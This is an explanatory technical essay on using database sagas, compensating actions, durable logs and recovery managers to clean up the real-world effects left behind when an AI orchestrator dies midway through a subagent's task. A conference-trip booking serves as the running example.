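# Sagas and compensating actions for an orphaned AI subagent's half-finished work

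## What a saga is and how an orphaned subagent leaves one half done

A saga is a long job that a program runs as a series of separate steps, each of which takes effect as soon as it finishes. For every step that can be undone, the designer supplies a compensating action (or compensation), a new action that counteracts the step, as a refund counteracts a charge. If the job cannot go on, the program runs the compensations for the steps it has completed. Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed the idea for databases in *Sagas* (1987). Programmers now use it mostly for business processes that cross several independent systems, such as an order that involves reserving an item, charging a card and shipping the goods.

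AI agents raise the same problem. An agent is a language model that works through a task in a loop, calling tools such as a booking service or a payment interface. For a large job, one agent, the orchestrator, often makes the plan and starts other agents, its subagents, to carry out parts of it. A subagent's actions have effects in outside systems, such as a charge, a reservation or a software release. If the orchestrator crashes or someone stops it midway, some of those effects are in place and others are missing. The principal, the person or organisation that authorised the agents to act on its behalf, may not find out for hours.

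Take a subagent with the job of arranging a conference trip. It has to book a flight and a hotel, pay the conference fee and write to the host. The orchestrator fails at 14:00, with the work in this state:

| Step | Price | State at 14:00 | Cost of undoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | €420 | Booked | Free until 18:00, then €120 |
| Hotel | €600 | Booked | €60 |
| Conference fee | €300 | Payment request sent, no reply | None, fully refundable |
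| Email to the host | – | Not sent | – |

### Why a database can roll back and a trip cannot

A database transaction is a group of reads and writes that the database treats as one unit. Transactions usually come with four guarantees, known as ACID. Atomicity means that either all of the writes take effect or none do. Consistency means that the transaction leaves the data in a correct state. Isolation keeps simultaneous transactions from interfering with each other, and durability means that a committed result survives a crash.

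Rollback works because the database controls everything the transaction has touched until it commits. *ACTA* (Chrysanthis and Ramamritham, 1992), a formal framework for comparing kinds of transaction, describes two ways to make rollback possible. The database can change the data in place and keep a log for recovery, or it can hold the changes on a list of intentions and apply them only at commitment. If a second transaction's result depends on a change being undone, the database has to abort that transaction too, which it can do because it controls both.

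Nobody has that control over the trip. The airline, the hotel and the conference's payment provider each run their own database, and each commits its own part when it accepts a request. By the time the subagent receives a booking reference, the airline's transaction is over and no outside command can roll it back. The subagent can only request a cancellation, on the airline's terms. Email is harder to undo, because the message is on someone else's machine and the recipient may already have read it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of memory and state in long-running agents, says that outside effects often have no literal undo because the agent does not own them.

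In principle, the companies could join their databases in a single distributed transaction. The standard protocol is two-phase commit, in which a coordinator asks every participant to prepare its part and keep it ready, then tells them to commit only if all have agreed. *Saga Transactions* (dimosr, 2019), an engineer's introduction to the pattern, argues that every system would have to support the protocol and that such protocols can significantly reduce availability and performance. An airline also seems unlikely to let a stranger's agent lock a seat while the agent compares hotels.

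### The 1987 model

Garcia-Molina and Salem addressed a narrower problem, inside a single database. Long-lived transactions held on to database resources and delayed the shorter transactions that make up most of the traffic. They proposed writing a long transaction as a sequence of ordinary ones that other transactions could interleave with. The job as a whole is then no longer atomic, but the database system guarantees that either all the transactions in the saga complete or compensating transactions run to amend the partial execution.

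In symbols, a saga has steps T1, …, Tn and compensations C1, …, Cn−1. The system guarantees that one of two sequences runs:

- T1, T2, …, Tn, in which case the saga has committed;
- T1, …, Tj, Cj, …, C1, for some j with 0 ≤ j < n, in which case it has aborted.

When j = 0, the saga stopped before any step took effect, so there is nothing to compensate. Compensations run in reverse order because a later step may depend on an earlier one. Chrysanthis and Ramamritham explain that the last step, Tn, has no compensation because the whole saga commits when Tn commits and can no longer abort. They also describe a variant in which Tn has a compensation, for designers who want to be able to change their minds after the last step.

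For the trip, T1 is the flight, T2 the hotel, T3 the conference fee and T4 the email. This order suits the original model because the email, the only step that can't be undone, comes last.

Salem (2018), in the encyclopedia entry *Sagas*, stresses that each step is atomic while the saga is not. Aborting a saga does not put everything back as it was, because a compensation undoes a step "from a semantic point of view", in Chrysanthis and Ramamritham's phrase, and need not restore the earlier state of the data. Cancelling the hotel booking frees the room, but the principal still owes €60 and the hotel still has the cancelled booking on file. These leftovers are the saga's residue. A compensation can also go wrong because, as *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out, it is itself an operation that depends on permissions and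 on other operations.

### Backward and forward recovery

Backward recovery compensates the completed steps, so that the job counts as not done. If the conference payment never went through, the sequence is T1, T2, C2, C1, which costs €60 before 18:00 and €180 afterwards. If the payment did go through, the refund (C3) has to come before the other compensations, and the sequence is T1, T2, T3, C3, C2, C1.

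The model depends on the system knowing which of these applies. That is reasonable within a database, because when a saga aborts during a step, the database aborts the step too, so the step leaves no effect and its compensation never starts. With a payment request to another company, the sender can't be sure whether the step took effect. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* points out that even an explicit error from a web service does not prove that nothing happened, and a missing response proves even less. At 14:00, the payment has an unknown outcome, so j is either 2 or 3 and nobody on the sending side can tell which.

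Forward recovery instead completes the remaining steps, so that the job counts as done. It needs save-points, which are durable records of how far the saga has got and of any data the later steps require. If there is one after every step, the program resumes at the first unfinished step and compensates nothing. Otherwise, it must first compensate any steps completed since the latest save-point. If the only save-point lies after T1 and the crash comes after T2, the full sequence is T1, T2, C2, T2, T3, …, Tn. In the trip example, this means paying €60 to cancel a hotel room and then booking it again, which a save-point after every step would avoid.

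That sequence fits neither of the two forms in the guarantee, and strict versions of the model don't allow it. In Chrysanthis and Ramamritham's axiomatic version, the failure of any step forces the whole saga to abort. They consider this inflexible, and show how to loosen the rules so that a saga can retry a failed step, try an alternative, or continue without a step that is not vital. The email to the host might be one such step. Other sagas contain a pivot, a step after which the saga must run forward rather than back, according to arc42, a reference site on software architecture.

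Temporal's *Saga Pattern* describes how to use sagas in a workflow engine, a program that runs multi-step jobs and keeps a durable record of their progress. Its example opens a customer account in four steps: create the account, add an address, add the client, and add a bank account. If the fourth step fails, the workflow disconnects any bank accounts, removes the client and clears the addresses, in that order. The first step has no compensation because an empty account does no harm. The last step has one because it may fail halfway, which differs from the 1987 scheme. For the same reason, Temporal recommends registering each compensation before its step runs. A card charge can succeed even if the confirmation never arrives, and a compensation registered only on success would then be missing. Registering compensations early means that each one must be harmless when there is nothing to undo.

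All of this depends on the durable record. *Consistency and Correctness in Data-Oriented Workflow Systems*, which describes a prototype that supports both transactional rollback and sagas, concludes that durability is essential for making sagas correct. In its experiments on an online-shop workload, transactions did better when few jobs competed for the same data, while sagas handled more work and avoided aborts when competition was high or individual steps took long. These results suggest that a saga suits an agent that deliberates between bookings, and the airline doesn't let the agent use a transaction anyway.

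### What other people see in the meantime

Each step in a saga takes effect immediately, so others can see and act on the saga's intermediate states. The individual steps are isolated, but the saga as a whole is not. dimosr gives the example of two customers who want the same product. The first customer's saga reserves the last item, so the second customer's saga aborts. The first customer then fails the credit check and compensation returns the item to stock, but the shop has already turned away the second customer, whom it could have served.

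Designers can lessen this problem by marking data as provisional. For example, a deposit marked "pending" signals to other programs that the money shouldn't be counted yet. But this works only if those programs act on the marking, and the subagent on the conference trip can't control how the hotel displays its free rooms. An orphaned saga prolongs the exposure, because the intermediate state remains until someone comes back to it. As long as the hotel booking exists, other guests may be told that the hotel is full, even though the traveller may never come.

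### Orchestrators, subagents and orphans

How agent systems divide the work determines who knows what when one part fails. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, a weblog post on that company's Research feature, quotes its engineers on the arrangement: a lead agent plans the research, starts three to five subagents in parallel, and gives each an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and clear boundaries. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a subagent normally starts with a fresh context window, the stretch of text a model can work from at one time. It does not see the parent's conversation. Apart from standing project instructions and some details of its environment, it has the task message that the parent wrote. The traffic back is just as thin, since the subagent's intermediate tool calls and results stay with the subagent and Anthropic's system returns only the final message to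 the parent. (A "fork", which copies the parent's conversation, is the exception.)

*The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) argues that this separation is the main benefit of subagents, more than speed, because it keeps detail out of the orchestrator's working memory. But it becomes awkward when something breaks. Halfway through the trip, the orchestrator's context may hold the plan and the reasons for it but no booking references. The subagent's context holds the references, but only as much of the purpose as the orchestrator wrote down.

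An orphaned subagent is one whose orchestrator crashed or was stopped before the subagent finished its work. In database theory, Chrysanthis and Ramamritham call a child transaction an orphan when its parent has terminated, and in the nested transactions they describe, an orphan cannot commit. Even a child that commits before then only passes its changes up to its parent, and they become permanent when the outermost transaction commits. If the parent fails first, the child's changes disappear. The flight booking, by contrast, became permanent when the airline accepted it, and the orchestrator's failure does not undo it.

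Agent frameworks differ in what they let an orphan do. When a parent dies, Jido, a framework in the Elixir programming language, can stop the child (the default), let it continue silently, or let it continue and signal to it that it is now an orphan. Jido uses the word only for children that survive, but a child that stops also leaves its effects behind. In OpenClaw, a widely used agent system, subagents carry on after their parent finishes or times out, but explicitly stopping the parent's run cancels them too, according to the documentation page *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*. These settings control whether the subagent keeps running, but they don't undo what it has already done. If it stops at 14:00, it leaves a flight and a hotel room booked. If it carries on, it may pay the fee a second time and write to the host about a trip that nobody is managing any more.

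### What disappears with the orchestrator

The plan may be the first thing lost when an orchestrator crashes. In a conventional saga, a programmer has written down T1 to Tn and their compensations before anything runs. The difficulties of agent work listed in *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) include long workflows that arise during execution and often involve outside resources without transactions. If the orchestrator makes up the plan as it goes, the remaining steps may exist only in its context. The lead agent in the system that Willison describes saves its plan to a separate memory because the system truncates its context beyond 200,000 tokens. The saved plan helps after a crash only if that memory outlives the process.

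The reasons for the plan are lost along with it, and a successor will probably find them harder to reconstruct than the plan itself. The principal may have wanted to attend only if a colleague could come, or may have chosen the hotel because a meeting was to take place there. A booking confirmation doesn't include these reasons, and without them a successor can finish booking the trip but cannot judge whether anyone still wants it.

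Whether the list of completed steps survives depends on where the system kept it. Anthropic stores subagent transcripts in separate files that persist independently of the main conversation. After a restart, OpenClaw resumes interrupted subagents in their old sessions if it can restore the original operator's authority, and the subagents check uncertain tool outcomes before continuing. An agent system that holds everything in working memory has neither a saved transcript nor a session to resume. Even a complete transcript shows only what the agent sent and received, so the conference payment appears in it as a request with no response. Sun and colleagues therefore set a higher standard, requiring agent systems to preserve effects, evidence and recovery data so that someone can reconstruct the state of the work without the model's context.

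The last loss is the trigger for any undo. In Temporal's example, the failed step raises an error, the surrounding workflow catches it and runs the compensations, and the engine ensures this happens even if the machine doing the work fails. In many agent systems, only the orchestrator fills this role, and it would have read the subagent's report and decided to cancel the hotel. dimosr names the central coordinator as a single point of failure even in ordinary sagas. In Jido, an orphan's attempts to report to its parent produce nothing until another coordinator explicitly adopts it. Few designs have anything else to fall back on, if the research literature is a guide: of the 435 works that *Always-On Agents* classified, only 27 expose any rollback mechanism. The airline's deadline still applies, and cancellation, which is free until 18:00, costs €120 from then on.

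## What to classify and record before the work starts

Anyone who takes over the conference trip after 14:00 needs the booking reference, the airline's terms and some proof of acting for the traveller to cancel the flight. Anything the agents kept only in working memory is lost with them. The airline could supply some of it again, but it may not discuss a passenger's ticket with an unfamiliar program. An orphan's work can therefore be recovered only to the extent that someone had stored what was needed before the orchestrator failed.

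### Five classes of effect

The preparation starts with what each action does to the outside world. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, classify effects by whether a later action can reverse them and whether the runtime can postpone them. (A runtime is the software that carries an agent's tool calls to the outside world, and Atomix is one.) Arslan (2026), in *Janus*, a runtime that also keeps a signed record of every decision, has a separate class for irreversible effects that no runtime can postpone. Put together, the two schemes give five classes:

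| Class | Example | Usual treatment | What an orphan leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bufferable | Edits to a local itinerary file | Stage the change until the job commits | Nothing outside |
| Reversible | Conference fee with a full refund | Act at once and store the compensation | An effect to compensate |
| Reversible at a cost | Hotel room with a €60 cancellation fee | Act at once and store the compensation | An effect to compensate, with residue |
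| Irreversible, but possible to hold back | Email to the host | Keep the call back until the job commits | An unsent message |
| Irreversible at once | Offer in a negotiation | Check, or ask a person, before acting | An effect nobody can undo |

The negotiation example comes from *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026). An agent can learn how the other side will react to an offer only by making it, so holding it back would defeat the offer's purpose.

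The class belongs to the action rather than the tool, because one booking tool may sell both refundable and non-refundable fares. Atomix handles this with adapters, code between the agent and each tool that works out the class from the arguments of the call. The class can also change with time. The flight in the example moves from "reversible" to "reversible at a cost" at 18:00, so the log needs that deadline as well as the class.

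Reversibility doesn't determine whether an action is safe to repeat. Trofimov and Novikov point out that deleting something twice has the same result as deleting it once, while adding one to a counter twice does not. Cancelling the hotel room a second time should do no harm, but booking it a second time costs another €600. A successor needs to know both whether an action can be reversed and whether it is safe to repeat, because it may have to repeat the action before it can decide whether to reverse it.

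A wrong class can be worse than none because the runtime will act on it. In trials of Atomix, the runtime held back all 500 emails that should not have gone out, but 300 of 500 were sent when the experimenters had misclassified them.

### Compensatable, pivot and retriable steps

The classes also restrict the order in which the steps can safely run. Mehrotra, Rastogi and colleagues (1992), in *A transaction model for multidatabase systems*, considered jobs that span several independent databases, and used compensation for some parts of a job and retrying for others. Zhang, Nodine and Bhargava (2001), in *Global Scheduling for Flexible Transactions in Heterogeneous Distributed Database Systems*, credit Mehrotra's group with a division into three kinds of step, which they define as follows:

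- A *compensatable* step has a compensation that undoes its meaning after it has committed. The model assumes that the compensation will succeed if the system keeps trying.
- A *retriable* step is certain to succeed after a finite number of attempts. Paying money into a bank account is retriable because accounts usually have no upper limit. Withdrawing money is not, because the balance may be too low.
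- A *pivot* is neither compensatable nor retriable. The standard example is a non-refundable plane ticket: nobody can undo the purchase, and no number of attempts guarantees it, because the ticket may never be available.

The compensatable steps have to commit first, then the pivot, then the retriable steps. Mehrotra's group allowed at most one pivot in a job.

If a step fails before the pivot commits, every completed step has a compensation, so the saga can run backward. Once the pivot has committed, the saga can't go back, but it can always go forward because every remaining step is certain to succeed eventually. If a step that might fail permanently comes after the pivot and does fail, the saga can go neither way. A second pivot would create the same problem. It is also a mistake to put an irreversible step before the pivot, such as announcing a purchase that then falls through. arc42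 lists this as a sequencing error and advises making the irreversible action either the pivot itself or a retriable step after it.

This order matters more for an orphaned subagent's saga than for an ordinary one, because whoever takes over may understand little of the plan. They can still tell from the log whether the pivot has committed, and therefore whether going back is an option.

At the prices given, the conference trip has no pivot. The flight, the hotel and the fee are all compensatable, and the email is retriable, since a mail server that is down today will probably accept it tomorrow. If the flight were non-refundable, it would be the pivot, and the original order would put it first. If the hotels were then full, the traveller would have a ticket but nowhere to stay. The safer order is hotel, fee, flight, email, where failing to get the ticket costs €60. However, the fare may rise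 while the agent books the hotel and pays the fee, and the agent still needs to look up flights first to know which nights to book.

Alternatives make the rule less rigid. In a travel example from Zhang and colleagues, the job buys a non-refundable ticket and then rents a car, and if the rental fails, it books a seat in a limousine. Neither is certain to be available, but the saga gets stuck only if both fail. A careful designer would end the list of alternatives with a step that can't fail, such as telling the traveller to take a taxi.

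*Consistency and Correctness in Data-Oriented Workflow Systems* sets a stricter rule. An irreversible step must come last, so a job with several such steps has to be split into several workflows, each ending in one of them. No workflow then has work left after its irreversible step. The difficulty is in getting from one workflow to the next, because someone still has to start the next one, and the log needs to show that there is one.

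Both rules assume that somebody knows the remaining steps, which is doubtful when an agent plans as it goes. Atomix deals with this by having the orchestrator "seal" a group of actions, declaring that no more will join it. The runtime holds back irreversible effects at least until then. If the orchestrator dies before sealing the group, the runtime has released none of the effects it was holding back.

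### The log entry, field by field

Existing systems each record part of what a successor needs. The prototype in *Consistency and Correctness in Data-Oriented Workflow Systems* has one table for the state of each workflow and another for the inputs, outputs and times of completed steps. *Cordon* (2026), a transaction system for agents, keeps an entry for each outgoing action with its destination, its content, the state of its authorisation, an idempotency key and its release status. For orphaned work, an entry should also identify the parties and contain a way back. At 14:00, the entries for the flight and the unanswered payment might look like this:

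| Field | Flight | Conference fee |
|---|---|---|
| Saga and step | trip-88, T1 | trip-88, T3 |
| Owner | Booking subagent, under orchestrator O-5 | Booking subagent, under orchestrator O-5 |
| Principal | The traveller | The traveller |
| Effect class | Reversible; at a cost from 18:00 | Reversible |
| Idempotency key | trip-88-T1 | trip-88-T3 |
| Intent (written before the call) | Buy one seat on the chosen flight for €420 | Pay €300 for one registration |
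| Result (written after the call) | Confirmed at 13:41 | None; request sent at 13:58 |
| Provider reference | K7Q2MX | None |
| Compensation and its arguments | Cancel booking K7Q2MX | Refund the €300 payment made under key trip-88-T3, if it exists |
| Deadline | 18:00 for free cancellation | None |
| Steps that depend on it | Hotel (arrival date), email | Email |

The owner is the agent currently responsible for the step. It needs a separate field from the principal because the owner changes when somebody takes over, while the principal stays the same.

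The intent should contain the exact request, not a summary. A language model that reads "pay the conference fee" may choose a different ticket category the second time. Trofimov and Novikov note that repeating a non-deterministic operation can produce a different effect instead of a duplicate. Approvals raise a similar problem. Arslan found that Janus tied a person's approval to an attempt at a step, not to the content of the request, so an approval for 100 could count for 1,000,000. The intent is also the natural place to record conditions that would otherwise be lost with the orchestrator, such as "only if my colleague is going".

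An idempotency key makes it safe to repeat a request. The provider stores the key with the outcome of the first request, and if the same key arrives again, it returns that outcome instead of charging a second time. For this to work after a crash, the key must be in the log before the first attempt, and every later attempt at the same step must reuse it. If a successor generates a new key, the provider treats its request as a new order.

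The provider also has to receive the key and honour it. Janus records a key for each effect it releases, but its proxy for ordinary agent tools doesn't forward the key, so a receiver that crashes during delivery may see the same call twice. For services that accept no keys, *Consistency and Correctness in Data-Oriented Workflow Systems* describes a workaround in which the platform reads the affected values before the call and compares them afterwards. The comparison proves nothing if someone else changed the values in the meantime. According to the paper, most platforms assume that the service handles repeats.

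The compensation usually needs two versions. Before the call there is no booking reference, so the best instruction is to reverse whatever happened under this key, if anything did. Once the reference arrives, the entry can hold a precise command. The deadline shows how long a successor can deliberate before the compensation becomes more expensive or impossible. The dependencies determine the order in which steps are undone, and both Atomix and Janus compensate dependent steps before the steps they rely on. The flight and the fee don't depend on each other here, so a successor could cancel the flight before 18:00 without first finding out what happened to the payment.

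### What a crash between two writes leaves behind

The record would need fewer fields if all the work happened in a single database. The prototype in *Consistency and Correctness in Data-Oriented Workflow Systems* writes the log entry and the changed data in one transaction, so that either both survive a crash or neither does. The system can then treat every logged step as complete and rerun any step that has no entry. An agent booking a flight can't update the airline's database and the saga log in one transaction, so a log of completed steps alone would be ambiguous. A missing entry could mean that the agent never tried to book the flight, or that it booked the flight and crashed before recording it.

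The remedy is to write before the call as well as after it. The runtime stores the intent, marks the step as sent, makes the call, and stores the result. Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, an operating layer for agents, uses a protocol of this kind and distinguishes the states in which a crash can leave it:

- *Before the intent is in the log.* No call has taken place, provided that the runtime never makes a call without an entry. There is nothing to undo.
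- *Between the intent and the call.* Nothing has happened outside. The successor can abandon the step and release any budget set aside for it, but only if the record establishes that the call never started.
- *Between the start of the call and the stored result.* The outcome is unknown. The conference fee is in this state.
- *Between the stored result and the next intent.* The step is complete and its compensation is ready. The successor lacks only the rest of the plan.

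The third state covers both lost replies and replies that arrived but were never logged. If the orchestrator and the subagent had both crashed just after the airline's confirmation arrived, the flight would be in this state too, because the airline would have issued a ticket but the log would contain neither the ticket nor its reference.

No system can mark a step and send its request in the same instant, so the mark has to come first. If a crash then occurs before the request goes out, the step looks sent when it wasn't, and the successor makes an unnecessary inquiry. In the opposite order, a crash could make a payment look unsent after it had gone out, and the successor might pay again. Zhang's system also treats a call as possibly sent when it can't tell, and its recovery never resends a call without knowing whether the first one went out.

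The runtime should store the result, the provider reference and the compensating command, with its details filled in, in a single write. If it stored them separately, a crash between writes could leave a confirmed flight with a cancellation command that lacks the booking number.

Writing these records takes little time. Arslan measured a median of about 5 milliseconds to check and durably record a step on a lightly loaded system, while a model may spend seconds choosing a hotel. The hard part is making every call go through the log. If an agent can also reach the payment service through an overlooked command line, the log will miss any calls made that way.

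### Acting at once or holding back

A runtime can let a call through immediately and rely on compensation, or it can hold the call in an outbox, a durable queue of actions that are not sent until the runtime releases them. Atomix does both. In its travel example, the flight, hotel and car reservations go out at once and the agent receives the real confirmations, while the confirmation email stays in the outbox. If the job commits, the runtime sends the email and treats the reservations as final, and if the job aborts, it cancels the reservations and discards the email.

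Holding back the email is useful for an orphan. If the orchestrator dies while the email is in the outbox, there is no message to retract, and at worst it is never sent. Compensation lacks this advantage because others can see the reservations from the start.

In an example from Trofimov and Novikov, an agent with a budget of €1,500 books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel in parallel to save time. Both bookings succeed, but the total is €100 over budget, so the agent cancels the hotel. The flight is non-refundable, which leaves the traveller with a ticket but no trip. If the agent had asked both companies for a price first, it would have noticed the problem before spending anything. Some providers also offer holds, which are provisional bookings that lapse unless the customer confirms them.

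But holding an action back delays it, and the last hotel room may go to someone else while the booking request sits in the outbox. Atomix also makes a group of actions wait until no earlier work on the same resources can interfere, so one hung agent can hold up the others until the orchestrator times it out. If the orchestrator has died, the email stays in the outbox until someone takes over.

The agent also has to continue without a real result, since Atomix gives it only a synthetic reply stating that the call is queued. That works for an email, because no later step needs anything from the mail server, but not for a flight if the next step needs the booking reference. The agent may also misread the reply and tell the principal that the email was sent. If the mail server later rejects the message, the agent will already have moved on, and if it was an orphan, there may be no agent left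 to receive the error.

An outbox also doesn't make several irreversible effects atomic. The runtime has to release them one at a time, and if the second fails permanently after the first has gone out, the job is stuck halfway. Mohammadi and colleagues accept this limit in Atomix, which retries a fixed number of times, then stops and records which effects went out and which failed. Trofimov and Novikov argue that avoiding the problem would require the tools to take part in a joint commit. The ordering rule therefore applies inside the outbox too, and the runtime should release effects that might fail before those that are certain to succeed.

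Holding actions in an outbox delays the problem of unknown outcomes but doesn't remove it, because a crash can still occur between sending an action and recording that it was sent. *Cordon* tracks whether each effect is pending, released, aborted or manually recovered, and relies on idempotency keys to prevent a second dispatch during recovery.

For most jobs, a mixture seems best. An agent can act immediately when an action is easy to undo and later steps need its actual result, and wait when an action can't be undone and no later step depends on its result. On the conference trip, the agent would book the flight and hotel immediately and send the email only after everything else is settled.

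### How much tools declare about their effects

Ideally, the company that runs the tool would supply the classes, keys and compensations. Many agents reach their tools through a standard interface called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Since March 2025, MCP has let a server attach four optional hints to each tool: whether it only reads, whether it is destructive, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether it interacts with an open-ended set of outside parties.

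Trofimov and Novikov surveyed how tools use these hints. Their snapshot of the official MCP registry, taken on 27 July 2026, listed 18,688 distinct servers. They excluded 9,454 that had no remote address and would have had to run locally. They requested a list of tools from each of the other 9,234, and 4,838 returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291 tools. Nearly all the rest failed to connect. The researchers recorded the hints without calling any of the tools.

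One publisher accounted for 44,227 of the tools, or 45%, and filled in all four hints on every one. The figures look quite different without it:

| Share of tools | All 98,291 | Without the dominant publisher |
|---|---|---|
| At least one hint present | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four hints present | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| No hints at all | 26.0% | 47.2% |
| Read-only, non-destructive, repeatable and open-world | 39.9% | 7.3% |
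| A destructiveness hint that applies | 12.9% | 11.7% |
| Declared destructive | 3.1% | 3.2% |

The second column is a better guide to the tools a designer will encounter, since the first mostly reflects one company's template. Outside that company, almost half the tools carry no information about their effects. More than half of all the tools in the census are declared read-only. These need no compensation, and the destructiveness hint is meaningless for them, so the 12.9% is less alarming than it looks. The census covers only servers that responded over the network, and local tools may differ.

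Even a full set of hints would leave most of the log entry blank. One hint can mark a repeated call as harmless, but no hint shows whether a tool accepts an idempotency key, so a designer has to check the tool's list of inputs. No hint gives the action that reverses a call, the deadline for reversing it, or a way to check whether an earlier call took effect. None shows whether the tool can stage an effect or offer a provisional booking. The hints are also only advisory, and the protocol does not enforce them.

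A later revision of MCP, from November 2025, added experimental "tasks", which give the caller a durable handle for checking the status of a long-running call. If the log contains that handle, a successor could use it to check what happened to the conference payment. But cancelling a task only asks it to stop and doesn't undo it. The handle can also get lost on its way back to the caller, who then doesn't know whether the request that created the task succeeded.

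Some tools probably have safeguards they don't declare, such as internal detection of duplicate payments, but a runtime that reads only the hints can't rely on them. For now, whoever deploys the agents has to write the missing information into adapters, one tool at a time. The code is short, about 17 lines per tool in Atomix, but someone must first read the airline's cancellation terms. For a tool nobody has examined, the cautious default is to treat every effect as immediately irreversible and ask a person before the call. Janus similarly requires, before work starts, that every step with an effect have either a compensation or a check that can stop it.

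## Who starts the recovery when the planner is gone

A saga log does nothing by itself. Some program or person has to notice that the conference trip has stopped, open the log and act before free cancellation of the flight ends at 18:00. With the orchestrator gone, six candidates could take over:

| Candidate | What it needs | What starts it | If it fails too | On the conference trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
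| Workflow engine | A full history of the orchestrator's steps and choices | Loss of the machine running the orchestrator | Another machine continues from the same history | Returns to the unanswered payment |
| Recovery manager | The saga log, with deadlines | A scan every few minutes | The next scheduled scan starts a fresh copy | Finds the overdue payment at 14:10 |
| Orphaned subagent | Instructions for this case | A signal that its orchestrator has died | Its working memory disappears | Has the booking references but not the reasons for the trip |
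| Replacement orchestrator | The plan, the reasons and the log | Another program or a person | The subagent becomes an orphan again | Adopts the subagent and asks what it has done |
| Outside service | Its own reservation and expiry time | Silence until the expiry time | It restores the reservation from its own database | Does nothing, because both bookings are final |
| Human operator | A readable log and access to the providers | An alert | The alert has to reach someone else | Can ring the hotel about the €60 |

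### Restarting the orchestrator from its history

If the orchestrator's program runs inside a workflow engine, it may not need a successor. The engine stores the result of every step. When the machine running the program fails, another machine runs the program again from the beginning, and the engine supplies the stored result for each completed step instead of repeating it. The program then resumes where it left off, with the same data.

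Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested recovery on DBOS, a workflow engine that runs as a library inside an application. The test program carried out a step with an outside effect, and Khan killed it while it waited for a person's decision. A new process resumed the workflow, and a separate ledger showed that the effect had happened exactly once.

An AI orchestrator's history has to include the model's outputs as well as its tool results, because a model that decides again may choose a different hotel from the one already booked. That history holds more information than any other candidate has, since it also includes the reasons for the trip. But the outcome of the conference payment is still unknown, so retrying it is safe only with the original idempotency key.

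Many agent frameworks also offer a "resume" feature, but it doesn't necessarily provide the same guarantee. Khan tested five such frameworks with simple programs in place of language models, and counted the effects in a ledger outside the framework. LangGraph saved the result of a completed task, but when Khan killed the process and resumed the run in a new one, the task ran again. The test run saved its progress five times, and Khan killed it after each save in turn. Completed work ran again in all four cases where the run was still unfinished. When a run paused for a person's approval, LangGraph didn't repeat completed tasks.

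According to CrewAI's documentation, it resumes without rerunning completed work, but it reran a completed step after a failure. Because it had rebuilt its internal state from the starting values, its own counter showed the right total, and the duplicate appeared only in the external ledger. After a crash in the middle of a step, the pydantic-graph framework would not load its own saved file, so it recovered nothing, although it also avoided repeating any work. LlamaIndex Workflows warns developers that, with one of its ways of pausing, earlier code will run again and must be safe to repeat.

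Restarting the orchestrator at 14:05 could buy a second €420 flight if the framework repeats completed work. DBOS avoided repeating work, but took 2.9 to 5 times as long as LangGraph to act on a person's answer. The delay seems minor for an agent that spends seconds on each decision. No engine helps if a bug in the orchestrator's own program caused the crash, since the restarted program will probably hit the same bug.

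### Cancelling an orchestrator and terminating it

People also stop orchestrators on purpose, and the command they use can determine whether any compensation runs. Temporal's *Cancellation and termination* describes two such commands in its workflow engine. Cancellation sends a request to the workflow's code, which can undo completed steps before the workflow closes. Termination closes the workflow immediately without notifying its code, so no cleanup runs, although Temporal records who stopped the workflow and why. Temporal's *Cancellation* therefore recommends termination only for a workflow that is stuck and can't respond to a cancellation request.

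If the trip ran as a Temporal workflow with compensations, cancelling it at 14:00 would release the flight and the hotel, while terminating it would leave both booked.

Cancellation works only if the developer has prepared for it. A cancelled section of a workflow can't start new calls to outside services, so compensations that begin inside it fail at once. Temporal advises running them in a separate scope that cancellation can't interrupt. A call already in progress receives the cancellation only when it sends a heartbeat, a regular signal to the server that it is still running, and a call that sends no heartbeats runs to its end. After a termination, the server doesn't notify the machines doing the work, according to an answer in the forum thread *What exactly happens when we do terminate and cancel a workflow?*. A hotel could therefore accept a booking a few seconds after the termination,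 when no workflow remains to compensate for it.

A subagent can run as a child workflow of its orchestrator. Temporal's *Parent Close Policy* lists three settings for what happens to the child when the parent closes:

- *Terminate*, the default, stops the child without any cleanup.
- *Request Cancel* sends the child a cancellation request, so its compensation code can run.
- *Abandon* leaves the child running as before.

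Only Request Cancel starts compensations when the parent ends. An abandoned child runs its compensation code only if it fails or someone cancels it. The default is fine for a child that searches or calculates, because that child leaves nothing to undo, but it is the wrong choice for the booking subagent.

The policy applies whether the parent completed, failed or timed out, according to another forum thread, *Parent and child workflow close policy*. It does not apply when a machine crashes, because the parent workflow stays open and continues on another machine.

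OpenClaw also treats a crash differently from a deliberate stop. Its automatic recovery after a restart skips any subagent that somebody explicitly stopped. This is sensible because a person who has just stopped an agent doesn't want it to restart on its own. But it also means that no agent goes back to deal with the flight and the hotel unless that person sends a new instruction. A stop command should therefore also mark the saga as unfinished, so that another candidate can find it.

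### A recovery manager that scans for overdue work

A recovery manager can find such a saga even if it had no earlier contact with the orchestrator. Microsoft's *Scheduler Agent Supervisor pattern*, from its guidance for cloud software, is a well-developed example. A scheduler runs the steps of a job and records their state in a durable store. It reaches each outside service through an "agent", which here means ordinary code for calling one service. A supervisor periodically checks the store for work that is past its deadline.

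In Microsoft's example of an online shop, each order has a record that lists the worker that has locked it, a processing deadline, a state and a failure count. If the worker dies, the state remains "processing" and the deadline passes. The supervisor then adds one to the failure count. If the count is below a set limit, the supervisor clears the lock, sets a new deadline and returns the order to "pending" so that any free worker can take it. If the count is above the limit, the supervisor marks the order as an error and alerts an operator. In longer jobs, it can also ask the scheduler to undo everything.

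The supervisor keeps nothing important in its own memory, so its failure does little harm. If it runs on a timer, the timer starts a new copy at the next scheduled run.

The pattern needs some changes to suit orphaned AI work. Microsoft's supervisor is designed without the logic for compensating a step. That logic is in the scheduler, which other infrastructure restarts after a crash. An orchestrator can't be restarted this way if its plan was never saved, so a recovery manager for agents has to read the compensations from the saga log and run them itself, or start a program that can.

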